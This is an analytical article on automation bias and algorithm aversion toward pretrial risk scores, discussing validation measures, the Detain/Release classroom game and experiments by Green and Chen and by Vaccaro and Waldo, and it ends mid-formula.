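# Automation bias toward unvalidated risk scores in pretrial decisions

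## Bail hearings, risk scores and what it means to validate one

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the accused person goes home or waits in jail until the case ends. Many courts now give the judge a risk score, a number or label (low, medium, high) that estimates how likely the person is to miss court or be arrested again if released. A score can help a judge who has little other information, but it can also mislead, because people often give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The danger is greatest where nobody has shown that the score predicts either outcome in the court that uses it. The bias is also hard to diagnose there, because an observer who doesn't know whether the score is accurate can't tell whether a judge who follows it is trusting it too much.

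### What the judge decides, and on what

Bail hearings have always rested on a prediction, but what judges try to predict has changed. Historically, according to Koepke and Robinson's *Danger Ahead*, judges asked only what it would take to bring the defendant back for trial. Over the later twentieth century, they also began to ask whether the defendant would commit a crime before trial, and in many courts this became the main question. The law lets judges weigh only those two outcomes when they choose between release and detention, according to *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023), a summary by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a group that helps courts adopt such tools.

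The judge can release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as check-ins or an ankle monitor, set bail, or order detention. Bail that a defendant cannot pay amounts to detention. In California, most people who post bail go through a bond company, which typically charges 10% of the amount and keeps the fee even if prosecutors never file charges, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). Over 96% of the state's criminal cases end before trial, according to the same report, so for nearly everyone the pretrial period is the whole case. The opening article of Federal Probation's *Special Issue on Advancing Evidence-Based Decision Making in Pretrial Services* (2024) cites many studies in which detained defendants had more convictions, longer sentences and more later crime than those released.

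All of this happens quickly and with little information. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Scan of Pretrial Practices* (2019) is based on reports from 89 counties and two independent cities. In 53% of the counties, defense lawyers did not meet their clients before the first appearance, and they attended it in only 45%. The pretrial staff who assemble the defendant's record are under similar pressure. Federal Probation lists heavy caseloads, too few staff and the short time between arrest and first appearance as obstacles to completing an assessment accurately, or at all.

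### How a few facts become a score

Developers search records of past defendants for facts that correlated with missed court dates or new arrests, then fit a statistical model that gives each fact a weight. The models are mostly simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, found only one criminal justice tool in use that relied on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

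The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is typical. Arnold Ventures, a foundation, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), a study for New Mexico's courts. Court staff look up nine facts: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether other charges are pending, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, court dates missed in the past two years, court dates missed before then, and any past sentence to incarceration. Each fact that counts against the defendant adds points. The weights seem to come from a logistic regression with the odds ratios rounded to whole numbers, so a fact that roughly doubles the odds of failure is worth about two points. The totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new criminal activity,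 plus a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. The flag is "yes" when the raw total is at least 4 out of a possible 7, according to the UNC School of Government Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Pretrial Risk Assessments in North Carolina* (2024).

The Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) also uses employment, drug use and time at the current address, so somebody has to interview the defendant. Some North Carolina counties have been giving it up because interviews take staff time and may introduce the interviewer's biases into the scoring. COMPAS is a commercial tool, and many experiments draw their cases from its scores in Broward County, Florida. Its vendor publishes little about how it works, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a linear regression.

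Many courts use a release conditions matrix, a table that converts a defendant's risk score, sometimes together with the type of charge, into a recommended level of supervision. Local officials draw up the matrix, so two defendants with identical PSA scores can get different recommendations in different counties. In North Carolina, the counties that use the PSA have between three and five levels. Koepke and Robinson argue that these tables contain a moral judgment about how much risk justifies taking a person's liberty, and that the public has had little say in it. A judge can depart from the recommendation, which is called an override.

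### What validation measures

Validation means testing a score against recorded outcomes. Researchers look up the scores of defendants whose cases are over and check who missed court or was arrested again. The percentage of correct predictions is close to useless as a summary of the results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time.

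The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick at random one defendant who failed and one who succeeded. The AUC is the chance that the one who failed had the higher score, with ties counting as half. Coin flips give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Severson and colleagues tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts, and the share of defendants who came to court fell at every step of the failure-to-appear scale:

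| Failure-to-appear score | Defendants | Came to court |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,875 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 3,069 | 83.2% |
| 3 | 2,013 | 72.8% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 63.3% |
| 5 | 1,004 | 50.0% |
| 6 | 710 | 48.5% |

Pairing every defendant in this table who missed court with every one who appeared gives an AUC of about 0.71, in line with the study's reported 0.713. This means that the score ranks the defendant who missed court as the higher risk in about seven out of ten pairs. That is much better than chance, but the score is still far from a reliable predictor of who will appear, since nearly half of the people with the worst possible score came to court. The violence flag performed much less well, with an AUC of 0.584.

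These figures are typical for the field. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, summarized by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC measures how often a tool ranks pairs of people in the right order. The number of people it mislabels also depends on where officials draw the line between "low" and "high", which the AUC doesn't take into account. Media Mobilizing Project, an advocacy group critical of the tools, therefore misreads an AUC of 0.65 when it takes the figure to mean that a tool mislabels over a third of the people it scores.

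It also contains no information about the level of risk. Calibration measures that. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the defendants to whom it assigns a 10% risk should fail. Unfortunately, very few validation studies report calibration, even though a tool can rank people equally well in two places while the same word corresponds to quite different levels of risk in each.

Two imaginary counties each release 1,000 defendants, and in each county the same tool labels 200 of them "high" and 800 "low". In the first county, 20% of the high group (40 people) and 5% of the low group (another 40) miss court. The second county sends text-message reminders, and its rates are half as large: 10% of the high group (20 people) and 2.5% of the low group (20). The AUC is 0.66 in both. A judge who moves from the first county to the second and still reads "high" as a 20% risk will overestimate the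 risk of every high-labeled defendant by a factor of two. If the judge detains anyone whose risk is above 15%, all 200 will go to jail, even though their 10% risk is below that threshold.

The same risk score may mean different things in two New Mexico districts. The AUC for court appearance was 0.704 in the First District, around Santa Fe, and 0.700 in the Thirteenth, but 65.0% of defendants came to court in the First and 78.9% in the Thirteenth. Part of the gap probably reflects a riskier mix of people in the First District, where the average failure-to-appear score among all assessed defendants was about half a point higher. But appearance falls by around eight percentage points with each one-point increase in score, so by a rough calculation the half-point difference would account for only about 4 of the 14 points. Severson and colleagues pool the two districts when they report appearance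 by score, so their figures don't show whether defendants who score a 3 are equally likely to appear in both.

Local validation tests a score on defendants from the court that uses it. This is needed because courts differ in their statutes, charging habits and defendants, and a tool usually loses some accuracy when an agency adopts it without adapting it. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* calls this loss predictive shrinkage. It can be severe for groups that the original data left out. Policy Research's three-year study found that most pretrial tools predict well, but that one common tool failed to predict missed court dates among Native American defendants in rural South Dakota. Scores can also become outdated. Koepke and Robinson coined the phrase "zombie predictions" for scores built on data from before a court introduced reminders and other help, and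 they expect such scores to overstate risk.

Even a careful local study covers only the defendants whom judges released, since a person in jail cannot miss court. Because of this selective feedback, the study cannot measure how the score would perform on everyone else.

### When a score counts as unvalidated

The word "unvalidated" covers several different situations, and they don't all call for the same distrust.

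The plainest example of an unvalidated score is one that nobody has tested. One North Carolina county wrote its own tool, which sorts people into three levels of supervision after an interview, and gives judges the result. The UNC School of Government Criminal Justice Innovation Lab reports that the county has not yet checked whether the tool predicts anything. The tool borrows many of its factors from the VPRAI, so it probably has some predictive value, but how much is unknown.

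More often, the tool has been tested, but somewhere else. A judge then has reason to expect it to rank defendants fairly well, but much less reason to trust particular percentages, as the two-county example shows. Wisconsin requires a warning about this gap when COMPAS scores appear in sentencing reports. A related problem arises when a county changes a tool after it has been tested. According to the Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools*, several counties have adapted national tools, especially the VPRAI, and may or may not have validated their versions.

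Wrong inputs can produce a wrong score even when the tool is sound. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, note that San Francisco's staff enter the PSA's facts by hand, which predictably leads to errors. It is hard to say how common these errors are. Sheriff's staff there recently reviewed 22 assessments and found them 98% accurate, but the Superior Court of California (2026) noted that the local agency completed 8,134 assessments in 2025, which makes the sample 0.27% of the total and the margin of error 20 to 21%. The 98% can't be the share of flawless assessments, because one faulty assessment in 22 would lower that share to 95%, so it presumably counts individual entries. Elsewhere there is even less evidence, and an article in Federal Probation reports no known attempt to assess whether pretrial staff score these tools accurately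 and consistently.

Finally, a score may have been validated as a prediction even though nobody has tested the recommendation attached to it. An AUC of 0.70 for missed court dates doesn't show that a defendant with a score of 4 should wear an ankle monitor, or that the monitor would help. Yet courts routinely use scores to justify decisions of this kind. In the Pretrial Justice Institute's survey, half of the counties used their tool to set money bail, and nearly three in four used it to choose between release and detention, which the institute regards as a misuse.

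### How many courts have run the test

The most recent national count is seven years old. The Pretrial Justice Institute's 2019 survey found that 45% of jurisdictions had validation studies, according to Media Mobilizing Project, which quotes the full document. Ten years earlier, the institute found that 41% used a tool validated in the previous five years. The two questions aren't quite the same, but the answers don't suggest much progress. In the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's 2017 *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment*, 83% of 12 states described their pretrial tool as validated, but that question went only to states with a single standard tool, and most places leave the choice to counties. Among tools that states had bought for any stage from pretrial to parole, 58% had no local validation.

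More recent counts each cover a single state. In North Carolina, 23 counties reported using a tool in 2024, 11 of them said which one, and 4 of those 11 reported a local validation. In New Mexico, 12 of the 13 judicial districts had the PSA by December 2025, and researchers had validated it in three. They had wanted to cover more districts but couldn't, because jail release logs were missing for at least 40% of cases and many of the surviving logs were handwritten or badly scanned. Courts need decent records of outcomes to learn whether their scores work, and many don't have them.

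California has the strictest written rule on validation. A 2019 law, SB 36, required pretrial agencies to validate their tools by January 2021 and at least every three years after that, according to Siskiyou County's *SB36 Pretrial Compliance*. All 58 of the state's trial courts now use a tool. But as of the Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024), only the 17 courts from an earlier pilot program had the systems to meet the law's reporting requirements, and four of those had stopped sending case-level data.

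Bernalillo County, which contains Albuquerque, began using the PSA for felony cases in June 2017, before testing it locally. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reports that the first local validation came in 2021 and drew on 10,289 cases from June 2017 to March 2020. For about four years, judges saw a score that had been tested extensively elsewhere but not in their own county. The validation found middling accuracy, with an AUC of 0.64 for both missed court dates and new crime, and 0.57 for the violence flag. These results support moderate trust in the two main scores, but a judge who trusted them in 2018 had no local evidence for doing so. The violence flag deserved less trust because it performed not much better than chance.

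### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots work with computers that monitor the aircraft and suggest actions. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, some participants had a reliable but imperfect computer aid and others had only the instruments. The group with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the instruments showed when the aid gave no alert (errors of omission), and they followed the aid's recommendations when the instruments, which were always right, contradicted them (errors of commission).

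Errors of commission and omission can both occur at a bail hearing. A judge makes an error of commission if a clerk enters someone else's convictions, the PSA score comes out at 5, and the judge orders detention even though the correct record is on the bench. If the score is 1 and the judge looks no further, the judge may make an error of omission by missing a threat against a witness that the police report describes but the PSA has no item for. An error of omission can occur even with a well-validated tool and perfect inputs.

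Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred a human forecaster, even one they had seen do worse. The same judge could show both, for instance by trusting the violence flag too much and the failure-to-appear score too little.

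Anchoring occurs when a number people see first pulls their later estimate toward it, even if the number is irrelevant. The number doesn't have to come from a machine. In a classic demonstration that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25 after a 10 and 45 after a 65. A judge whose estimate moves toward a risk score might trust the tool or might simply be anchored by the number. Researchers can't tell which from the judge's behavior alone, but they can test the two explanations by showing some people the same number with a different source attached.

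### How far a score moves an estimate

Experiments on this subject often ask for an estimate twice, before and after the person sees the score. Influence is then the share of the distance to the score that the person travels:

I = (p − b) / (r − b)

Here b is the unaided estimate, r is the score as a percentage, and p is the final estimate. Someone who starts at 30%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 50% has moved 20 points out of a possible 30, so I = 0.67. A value of 0 means the person ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. When b and r are close, a small move can produce an extreme value (a move from 30% to 35% after a score of 32% gives I = 2.5), and when they are equal, I is undefined. It can rarely be calculated in a real courtroom, because the judge usually gets the score along with everything else and never records an estimate without it. It also misses most errors of omission,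 which come from what the person failed to look for.

Is 0.67 too much? That depends on how good the score is compared with the person. Suppose that a judge's unaided estimates typically miss the true risk by 20 percentage points and the score misses by 10, and that the two sets of errors are independent and lean in neither direction. The blend with the smallest expected squared error then gives the score a weight of 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. A judge with an influence of 0.67 is using the score slightly too little, which is mild algorithm aversion. Swap the two error sizes and the best weight drops to 0.2. The same judge, making the same move from 30% to 50%, now shows marked automation bias. (Real errors overlap, since judge and tool read the same criminal record, and in this example overlap would push the two best weights further apart.)

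For most real scores, nobody knows these error sizes, especially in courts that haven't validated the score locally. Strong influence of such a score on decisions is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove anything yet. The right weight for a score is easy to calculate only when the score is pure noise, as in the classroom simulation Detain/Release. The weight should then be zero, so any consistent movement toward the score is a mistake.

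## A classroom simulation in which the risk score was random

In 2018 and 2019, law students at Georgetown played a web-based game in which they acted as a county judge and decided whether imaginary defendants should wait for trial in jail. Keith Porcaro, who designed the software and taught the course with Jason Tashea, describes the game and the accompanying lesson in *Detain/Release* (2021). Each defendant came with a risk score, and the students learned only at the end that the software had drawn the scores at random. By then, one class had detained nearly everyone labeled a high risk for violence. However, the game also used the scores to determine what released defendants did, so following them made more sense than the students could have known, and the result is a less clear example of automation bias than it first appears.

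### How the game works

The game replaced a lecture that had gone badly. According to Tashea, students in the course's first year understood the law on risk assessment but nearly rebelled over the regression analysis. The teachers dropped the equations and had the next two classes make the decisions themselves.

Each defendant appears on a digital card with basic biographical details, a deliberately distorted photograph, a charge, a short statement from the defendant and a recommendation from the prosecutor. The card also rates the defendant low, medium or high on three risks: missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. Players don't learn how the game assigns these labels or what percentages they stand for. They can only detain or release the defendant, without the option of bail or an ankle monitor.

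The game ends if either of two meters fills, one for jail space and one for public fear. Each detained defendant takes up jail space for a time that depends on the charge. If a released defendant misses court or commits a crime, a mock newspaper notice appears somewhere among the next ten cards and public fear rises. Serious violations raise it more, and it falls over time. Porcaro balanced the default settings so that a player who detains everyone lasts about as long as one who releases everyone.

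The lesson takes about 90 minutes. Students first play alone with ten defendants and no risk scores, then play three full runs in small groups with the scores. Between runs, the teachers lecture briefly on bail and risk assessment, ask the groups to explain how they are deciding, and reveal a little more about the mechanics. A dashboard on the wall shows how each group is doing and how often the class has followed the score and the prosecutor. Law students tended to treat it as a scoreboard, which the teachers had to discourage. Near the end, the dashboard lists how detention affected the people the class jailed, such as lost jobs and guilty pleas. The teachers then disclose that the score is mostly fake and that the rules the students worked out to correct it are illusory.

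### What the teachers saw

Tashea reports that in one class, students detained defendants labeled high risk for violence 95% of the time. Other items on the card, such as the defendant's statement and the prosecutor's recommendation, correlated little with the class's decisions. The same pattern appeared in other classes and presentations.

According to Porcaro, few participants suspected the score, and most took it for a real but imperfect tool. They tried to guess which facts it used, then compensated for the ones they thought it missed. These ad hoc adjustments followed rules the participants had devised themselves, without evidence that the rules improved prediction. Legal and technology professionals who played shorter versions accepted the score about as readily as the students did, and even expert participants assumed it was based on real, hidden factors.

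These are anecdotes, as Porcaro acknowledges, and there was no control group. Neither teacher reports how many decisions the 95% covers, or how often the class detained people with medium or low labels, so it's unclear how much difference the label made. The practice run without scores doesn't settle this, because it always came first and students played it alone while they were still learning the game. A difference between that run and the later ones could have several causes.

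The students also had ordinary reasons to go along with the score. Their own teachers had given them the tool, and Porcaro suspects that this authority explains part of their trust. The label "high risk of violence" is also alarming, whoever assigns it. No comparison group saw the same label attributed to another source, such as a police officer, so the results can't separate trust in the tool from anchoring.

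### Why a random score predicted outcomes

In a real court, the facts about a person determine the score, which is a guess about what that person will do. The Detain/Release software instead draws the labels at random, ignoring the charge and everything else on the card, and then uses them to determine how the defendant behaves. Porcaro chose this design partly to avoid generating a criminal history for each defendant.

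When a player releases a defendant, the software starts with the label for missing court. By default, it sets the defendant's true risk to match the label 80% of the time and to each of the other two levels 10% of the time. It then draws an outcome using the probability for that true risk. If the defendant comes to court, the software repeats the process for new crime, and if there is no new crime, for violence.

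The true risks for violence are 2.5% (high), 1% (medium) and 0.5% (low). For a defendant labeled "high" who gets as far as the violence test, the chance of a violent crime is therefore:

0.8 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 2.15%

For a defendant labeled "low", it is:

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 1% + 0.1 × 2.5% = 0.75%

The lower half of this table shows the same calculation for the other labels. The figures for new crime and violence apply to defendants who reach those tests.

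| | Missed court | New crime | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk high | 7.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| True risk medium | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| True risk low | 2.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Labeled high | 6.75% | 4.35% | 2.15% |
| Labeled medium | 5.00% | 2.60% | 1.10% |
| Labeled low | 3.25% | 1.55% | 0.75% |

So the labels predicted outcomes in the game. A defendant labeled "high" for violence was nearly three times as likely to commit a violent crime as one labeled "low". If the three labels are equally common, the violence label has an AUC of about 0.62, slightly higher than the 0.57 that researchers measured for the PSA's real violence flag in Bernalillo County.

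The score was assigned at random, but it deserved some weight because it was the only thing on the card that determined how likely a defendant was to violate. The charge affected how long a detainee occupied a jail bed and how much fear a violation caused. A player with limited jail space would generally do well to save it for people with the worst risk labels, which is roughly what the students did.

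The students had no way of knowing this, so to them the score was unvalidated. If the accuracy setting had been one in three instead of 80%, all three true risks would have been equally likely whatever the label, and the labels would have been worthless. The cards would have looked the same, and the students would presumably have treated them the same way. The class is therefore decent anecdotal evidence that people will treat a score as authoritative when nobody has given them a reason to, but not that doing so made the students' decisions worse.

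The students may well have overestimated what "high" meant, though. About 98 in 100 of the defendants with that label would not have committed a violent crime. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses the "number needed to detain", the number of flagged people a court must jail to prevent one violent offense. At a risk of 2.15%, it is about 47. Violent rearrest is also rare in real cases, at 2% to 5% of released defendants in most jurisdictions by Pollanen's account. In Cook County, Illinois, it was about 1% for people with the PSA's violence flag and 0.5% for people without it, according to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*. Some students would still have detained defendants at a risk of 2%, especially with the fear meter in view, but it seems unlikely that they would have done so 95% of the time.

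The ad hoc adjustments, however, probably made predictions worse. Suppose one jail bed is left. One defendant has an assault charge and a "low" label for violence, and the other has a forgery charge and a "high" label. A student who believes that the score overlooks the charge might detain the first and release the second. In the game, only the label predicts violence, so this means jailing someone with a 0.75% risk and releasing someone with a 2.15% risk. The same adjustment might be sensible with a real defendant.

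The prosecutor's advice was misleading in a different way, because the software generated it from the risk score. On the default settings, the prosecutor always requests detention if any of the three risks is labeled "high" or if all three are labeled "medium". The chance is 95% with two mediums, 40% with one, and 5% with three lows. A player who saw a "high" label and then a prosecutor asking for detention might reasonably have felt that two sources agreed, but the request was not independent evidence of risk.

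These settings may also explain why the prosecutor's advice correlated so weakly with the students' decisions. If the labels are equally common and independent, the prosecutor asks for detention in 89% of cases, so the advice varies too little to correlate strongly with what the students decided.

### What the newspaper notices could teach

The notices were the players' only evidence about whether the score worked. A player who wanted to use them to check the violence label would have to release some people labeled "high" and some labeled "low", and see whether the first group committed more violence. The usual standard for such a test is a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of releases needed in each group is then approximately:

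n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.0215 and p₂ = 0.0075, n is about 1,140. This assumes the version of the game that tests each released defendant once, and it counts only defendants who reach the violence test. A player who decided a case every five seconds for the entire 90-minute lesson, with no lectures or discussion, would see 1,080 defendants in total. The other two labels are somewhat easier to check, but each would still take around 600 releases per group.

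Following the score makes it even harder for players to find out whether it works. A class that detains 95% of the defendants labeled "high" would need to see 22,800 of them to collect 1,140 releases. The same selective feedback limits validation studies in real courts, where judges who trust a label more also learn less about its accuracy.

A more realistic player might release 20 defendants of each kind. The "high" group then has only about a 31% chance of committing more violent crimes than the "low" group. There is a 9% chance of the reverse, which would suggest that the label was backwards, and a 59% chance of a tie, nearly always because neither group commits any violent crimes.

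The game also has a cumulative version, which gives players more evidence by testing every released defendant again after each decision. After ten tests, and leaving aside missed court dates and other crimes, the chance of violence would be about 20% for a defendant labeled "high" and 7% for one labeled "low". Telling those rates apart would take about 120 releases in each group, which is still a lot for one run. Players would also have to remember the labels of people they released many cards earlier.

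Within a run or two, a player could learn from the notices that missed court dates were more common than crimes and that crimes raised public fear more. But no player could learn from them whether the labels ranked defendants correctly or whether a homemade correction helped. Porcaro wonders whether a judge could tell a high-quality risk assessment from a well-made placebo, and in this game, a player with only the notices to go on could not.

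### Rules that players invented

Students in a University of British Columbia course have played Detain/Release as an assignment and blogged about it. Their posts can't show how common any reaction is, and the course had already covered the ethical problems of algorithms, which should have made these players warier than most. The posts are still useful for seeing how people arrived at their rules.

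One player in *The Simulation Experience* lost an early run by releasing too many people, and from then on detained a defendant only if the labels for missing court and new crime were both medium or higher, ignoring everything else on the card. With this rule the player got through the game without filling either meter, and describes a "misguided sense of security" from following a score.

That win is very weak evidence that the rule works. If the labels are equally common and independent, the rule detains 44% of defendants, a moderate share in a game that penalizes detaining too many or too few. In the version that tests each person once, a player using the rule would expect about 1.6 notices for every 20 releases, compared with about 1.8 for a player who detained the same number of people at random. The rule does slightly better because the labels are informative, but nobody could notice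 a difference that small in one run.

Another player lost the judge's re-election after focusing on the label for missing court. One or two prominent reports of new crimes had pushed public fear very high. In the next run, described in *Task 11*, this player also gave weight to the label for new crime and automatically detained anyone with two red labels. Fear stayed lower and the jail got fuller. The change made some sense, because new crimes do raise fear more than missed court dates do. But a couple of bad reports can turn up under almost any rule, so they were weak evidence that the new weights predicted behavior better.

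In *Task #11*, a player reports noticing that some people charged with assault had a low risk of violence. The game assigned labels without regard to the charge, so this had to happen often, and it was probably the best clue on the cards that the score was random. The player was surprised, but wondered whether the software was using personal history or demographics. This is a reasonable guess about a real tool, and it shows how hard it is to discredit a score whose workings are hidden, because users can attribute almost any odd result to something they can't see.

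Unlike players who put the risk score first, *Detain/Release Task 11* (2025) gave priority to the severity of the charge and the prosecutor's recommendation, and lost one run to overcrowding and the other to public opinion. The software generated the prosecutor's recommendation from the score, so the player was still partly following the score.

### Testing whether a score changes priorities

*Detain/Release*, a short summary of the game from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, concludes that the mere presence of a risk tool can reframe a judge's decision and create new biases, however good or bad the tool is. The classroom exercise can't establish this, because no comparable group made the same decisions without a score.

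Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ran a controlled experiment on the first part of the claim. A score can change how risky the defendant seems, which is its purpose. It can also change how much a given level of risk matters compared with other considerations, such as the defendant's liberty. If a judge sees a score and detains someone, the decision alone doesn't show which happened. In an earlier experiment, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one when they saw a score, but the experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

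Green and Chen had separate groups estimate risk and make decisions, because asking someone to estimate risk would make them think about it whether or not they saw a score, and that would spoil the comparison between people who saw a score and people who didn't. They recruited 2,685 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analyzed the results of the 2,140 who finished and passed the quality checks. Of these, 1,040 worked on pretrial cases. Some saw a risk score and some didn't. Within each condition, about three quarters of the participants decided whether to detain or release 30 defendants, and the rest estimated the risk of 40 defendants. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant as the "perceived risk" for the people who made decisions about that defendant in the same condition.

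Green and Chen validated the score used in this experiment. They built it from the records of released felony defendants in large US counties, and it predicted missed court dates or rearrest with an AUC of 0.67 on held-out cases. Participants read about its training data and accuracy before they started. Unlike the Georgetown students, they had good reason to give the score some weight, and their risk estimates became more accurate when they saw it.

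The score also made decisions depend more steeply on perceived risk. Without it, each additional 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82. With it, the multiplier was 2.39. The fitted model gives these detention rates:

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | −5.9 |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | −6.3 |
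| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | −1.8 |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | +4.7 |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | +8.7 |
| 80% | 88.5% | 95.4% | +6.9 |

The two curves cross at a perceived risk of about 42%. Below that point, participants who saw the score were more lenient than those who didn't toward defendants who seemed equally risky, and above it they were harsher. The score made detention decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk, but it didn't make participants more punitive on average. Those who saw it detained slightly fewer people, 42.1% compared with 44.5%.

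This increased racial disparity in detention. Black defendants in the data had higher recorded rates of missed court appearances and rearrest, so a stronger response to risk affected them more. Green and Chen simulated decisions for 4,375 other defendants to isolate the effect of the change in priorities. The change reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, widening the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

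Participants didn't seem to notice the change in themselves. After making their decisions, those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked to divide 100 points among goals such as preventing crime and protecting freedom. If this carries over to judges, their sincere assurance that the score is only one factor is weak evidence of how much it influences them.

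Green and Chen argue that the score did not produce the pattern in the table by making people more certain of their risk estimates. Greater certainty would produce the same pattern without any change in values, because it gives people better grounds to detain defendants they think are dangerous and release those they think are safe. But participants who saw the score reported no more confidence in their decisions than those who didn't. Green and Chen also point to a second part of the experiment, in which 1,100 people handled applications for government home improvement loans. More confidence that an applicant will repay should not lead to more rejections, yet seeing a score roughly doubled the odds of rejection at a given perceived risk, even when that risk was close to zero.

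The loan result also has a weakness. Average perceived risk fell from 38.5% to 24.3% when people saw the score, while the rejection rate hardly changed (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it). Green and Chen infer that participants became more averse to risk, which offset the lower risk estimates. But those estimates came from the prediction group, whose members earned a bonus for accuracy and answered on the same percentage scale as the score. They had more reason to adopt the score than the people making decisions did. If the decision group adopted it only partly, rejections could stay roughly level without any increase in risk aversion.

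Green and Chen reject this explanation because, among applicants whose perceived risk fell, almost half became more likely to be rejected. They argue that it would require the score to have pushed the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. But chance would also produce a roughly even split if the decision group had barely reacted to the score. The group did react somewhat, since rejections tended to fall further for applicants whose perceived risk fell further, so chance probably can't fully explain the split.

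The same problem could affect the pretrial result. When people in the prediction group saw the score, the extra risk they attached to a past missed court date dropped from about 28 percentage points to about 20. If the decision group adjusted less, the same differences in detention would span a narrower range of measured risk, and the curve would look steeper even if nobody's priorities had changed. This wouldn't easily explain why detention fell among defendants who seemed low-risk in both conditions. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that showing a score changes decisions than that it changes what people care about.

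The participants were also laypeople assessing profiles online, and their decisions affected no real defendant. Green and Chen note that judges share many of the biases that laypeople show in experiments, but that professional identity affects how experts respond to these tools. Every participant in the score condition saw the same validated tool, so the experiment did not test the boldest part of the classroom claim, that a score reframes decisions regardless of its quality. Testing that requires showing people scores of different quality, including some that are wrong.

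## Scores that were shifted on purpose or wrong by accident

Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo raised or lowered COMPAS scores by three points, and people who saw the altered scores moved their own ratings of the defendants in the same direction. At a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, a software fault gave staff the wrong scores for real families, and the staff often decided much as they would have with the right ones. In both cases researchers knew what the score should have been, so they could check how closely people followed the error. A person who gives a score moderate weight could produce most of both results, even though they look contradictory.

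### An accurate score that didn't help

Vaccaro and Waldo used 40 real defendants from Broward County, drawn at random from records that show who went on to reoffend. They included only Black and white defendants and left out cannabis charges because pilot participants had objected that cannabis was legal. A short paragraph described each defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. Participants rated the defendant's risk and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years, which is much longer than most defendants spend awaiting trial. They earned $1, plus a $2 bonus if more than 65% of their predictions were correct.

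The first experiment tested unaltered COMPAS scores. It had 225 participants from Mechanical Turk, 75 in each of three groups:

| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and COMPAS score | 51.0% |
| Profile, COMPAS score and a warning | 53.5% |

COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time, equivalent to 26 of the 40 defendants. Participants who saw its scores could have nearly matched that by copying them, but they did slightly worse than participants who saw no score. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.146). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 7.5 percentage points worse to 1 point better, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that the score didn't help much.

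Participants got less out of the score than its accuracy warranted, which by the definitions used here is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. Some said they ignored the score, some said they relied on it heavily, and others said they used it as a starting point or a check on their own view. Nobody had told them how accurate it was, whereas Green and Chen's participants, who had read about their tool's accuracy and training data, made better estimates when they saw its scores.

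The warning used wording that Wisconsin's Supreme Court had recommended. It said that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk. Participants who saw it were 2.5 points more accurate than those who saw the score alone, a difference that could again be due to chance (p = 0.149). None of them mentioned the warning when asked how they had used the scores.

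This warning was about racial bias, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether it worked. *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making* (Vaccaro, 2019), the Harvard undergraduate thesis that reports the same research, also compared error rates by race. Seeing COMPAS scores shifted participants' predictions in favor of white defendants, and the warning did not significantly change this either. But with 75 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and later tests of warnings were larger.

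### Moving every score by three points

The other experiment used the same 40 defendants and the same format, but altered the scores. One group saw low versions and the other saw high versions, according to these formulas:

Low score = max(0, COMPAS − 3)

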